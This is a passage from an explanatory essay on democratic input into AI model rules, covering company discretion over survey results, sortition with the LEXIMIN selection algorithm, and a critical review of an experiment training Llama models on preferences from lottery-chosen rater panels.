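The case against discretion is that the company has its own interests. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* cites a study by Groves and colleagues that found AI companies often put business interests ahead of society's needs when they engaged with the public. The paper also places surveys on the fourth of the eight rungs of "Arnstein's ladder", a ranking of how much power the public has in a planning process. On this rung, called consultation, people give their views and someone else makes the decision.

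Discretion also lets a company adopt the findings it likes and present them as the public's wishes. Bourdieu made this complaint about politicians, who he said had once claimed God was on their side and now claimed public opinion was. A company that collects hundreds of suggestions will almost always find some it already favored.

These arguments mainly conflict over how much discretion a company should have. A developer seems justified in refusing a popular request that would help people manipulate voters, but much less so in refusing one because it is bad for business. Outsiders can tell these reasons apart more easily if the company says which decisions public input can change before seeing the public's answers, and then explains each refusal. OpenAI has partly done this by saying that public input is less likely to change the higher-ranking rules in its Model Spec.

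OpenAI raises another concern about legitimacy. If software turns people's rankings into proposed rules, the process is harder for humans to interpret and may not have enough authority, however good the sample was.

### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly could address several of these problems. Its members resemble the public, they have time to deliberate, and a government can give them a formal role. Choosing people for such a role by lottery is called *sortition*.

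Organizers usually hold the lottery after people have volunteered. They invite a large number of people, pool those willing to take part, then set quotas and draw an assembly that meets them. Suppose the pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and the organizers need 7 graduates and 13 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 7/80 chance of being drawn, or about 9 percent, and each non-graduate has a 13/20 chance, or 65 percent.

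With quotas on many traits, a huge number of panels may qualify, and a poorly designed method could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues addressed this in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). One of their procedures, LEXIMIN, chooses among all possible lotteries over panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Volunteers with the same traits always have the same chance.

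LEXIMIN is fair to the people in the pool, but anyone who never volunteered has no chance of being selected. If people who want AI development to slow down are less likely to volunteer than others in their demographic group, filling every quota will not correct the shortage, just as it would not on an opt-in panel. The British study of climate assemblies found a related weakness in demographic quotas, which brought panels no closer to the pool's views than a random draw did.

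An assembly can have authority that a survey lacks, but that authority comes from whoever set it up, and the public can't vote the members out. Members have a recognized role if a parliament creates the assembly and promises to vote on its proposals, but if an AI company creates it and can ignore the result, the assembly is a better-informed form of consultation than a survey.

### Training a model on a panel chosen by lot

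In February 2026, Sana and colleagues tested whether selecting raters in this way changes a trained model. They used preference data from 1,394 PRISM participants, who had compared answers from AI models. They used LEXIMIN to select a panel of 145 who matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They could not find a larger panel that met all the quotas, which let each group's share vary by up to a tenth of its target. They also had to include people from outside the United States, and only 56 of the 145 were in the US sample.

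They then compared five versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model:

- *Base* had no additional training.
- *Full* learned from all 1,394 people, without weights.
- *US-Rep* learned from 230 people in a sample that PRISM's creators had designed to represent Americans.
- *Hard Panel* learned only from the 145 people chosen by lot.
- *Soft Panel* learned from everyone, but gave each person a weight equal to their chance of selection for the panel. In the example of the 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, each non-graduate would count about seven times as much as each graduate.

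To test the models, Sana and colleagues used a 75-clause constitution from the 2023 experiment in which Americans proposed rules for Claude. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five models' answers by how well they fitted the clause, repeating each ranking five times with the answers in random order. These are the results for the largest model, where the score is the average number of other models that each version beat:

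| Version | People | Comparisons used in training | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full | 1,394, unweighted | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Base | None | None | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, Hard Panel beat Full 61.8 percent of the time and beat US-Rep 57.6 percent of the time. Soft Panel beat Full only 52.0 percent of the time. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

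In Sana and colleagues' experiment, changing whose preferences a model learned from clearly changed its behavior. They also conclude that demographic representativeness brought the models closer to the public's values, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the versions differed in other ways too.

The main problem is that Sana and colleagues did not train a model on data from 145 people chosen purely at random. The two versions trained on the fewest people came first and second, so a small dataset may itself have been an advantage. Every version was trained for the same number of steps, so Hard Panel was trained on each comparison about 20 times and Full on each one twice. Sana and colleagues checked for this by retraining Hard Panel and US-Rep with fewer steps, and the order did not change, but Hard Panel was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

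Soft Panel's performance is another reason to doubt that the right demographic mix explains most of Hard Panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that Soft Panel's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have chosen, so if the mix did explain most of the lead, Soft Panel should probably have done much better. Hard Panel was also a single draw, and another 145 people with the same demographics might have produced a different score. The published confidence intervals don't account for this, because they reflect variation among the rankings, not among panels.

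Soft Panel and Full make the fairest comparison because both used the same 57,750 judgments, but they differed in more than the demographic weights. Soft Panel gave people equal influence before applying the weights, while Full gave more influence to people who had supplied more judgments. The judge also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time, so a slight difference in length could affect a result as close as 52 to 48.

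Most of Hard Panel's members were not in the US sample, so its win over US-Rep is also odd if the test measured how well a model reflected American values. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN may have covered rare combinations of traits better or reduced the influence of unusual individuals, but leave both ideas for later work. The constitution is an imperfect standard too, because its 1,002 participants were not balanced on race and had all heard something about generative AI.

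A more convincing experiment would train models on, say, 20 panels of 145 people chosen by lot under quotas and 20 panels of the same size chosen at random from the same pool. People, rather than GPT-5.2, could judge the answers. If the models trained on quota panels consistently scored higher, demographics would be the likely reason. Sana and colleagues call quotas imperfect proxies for values and write that demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy.
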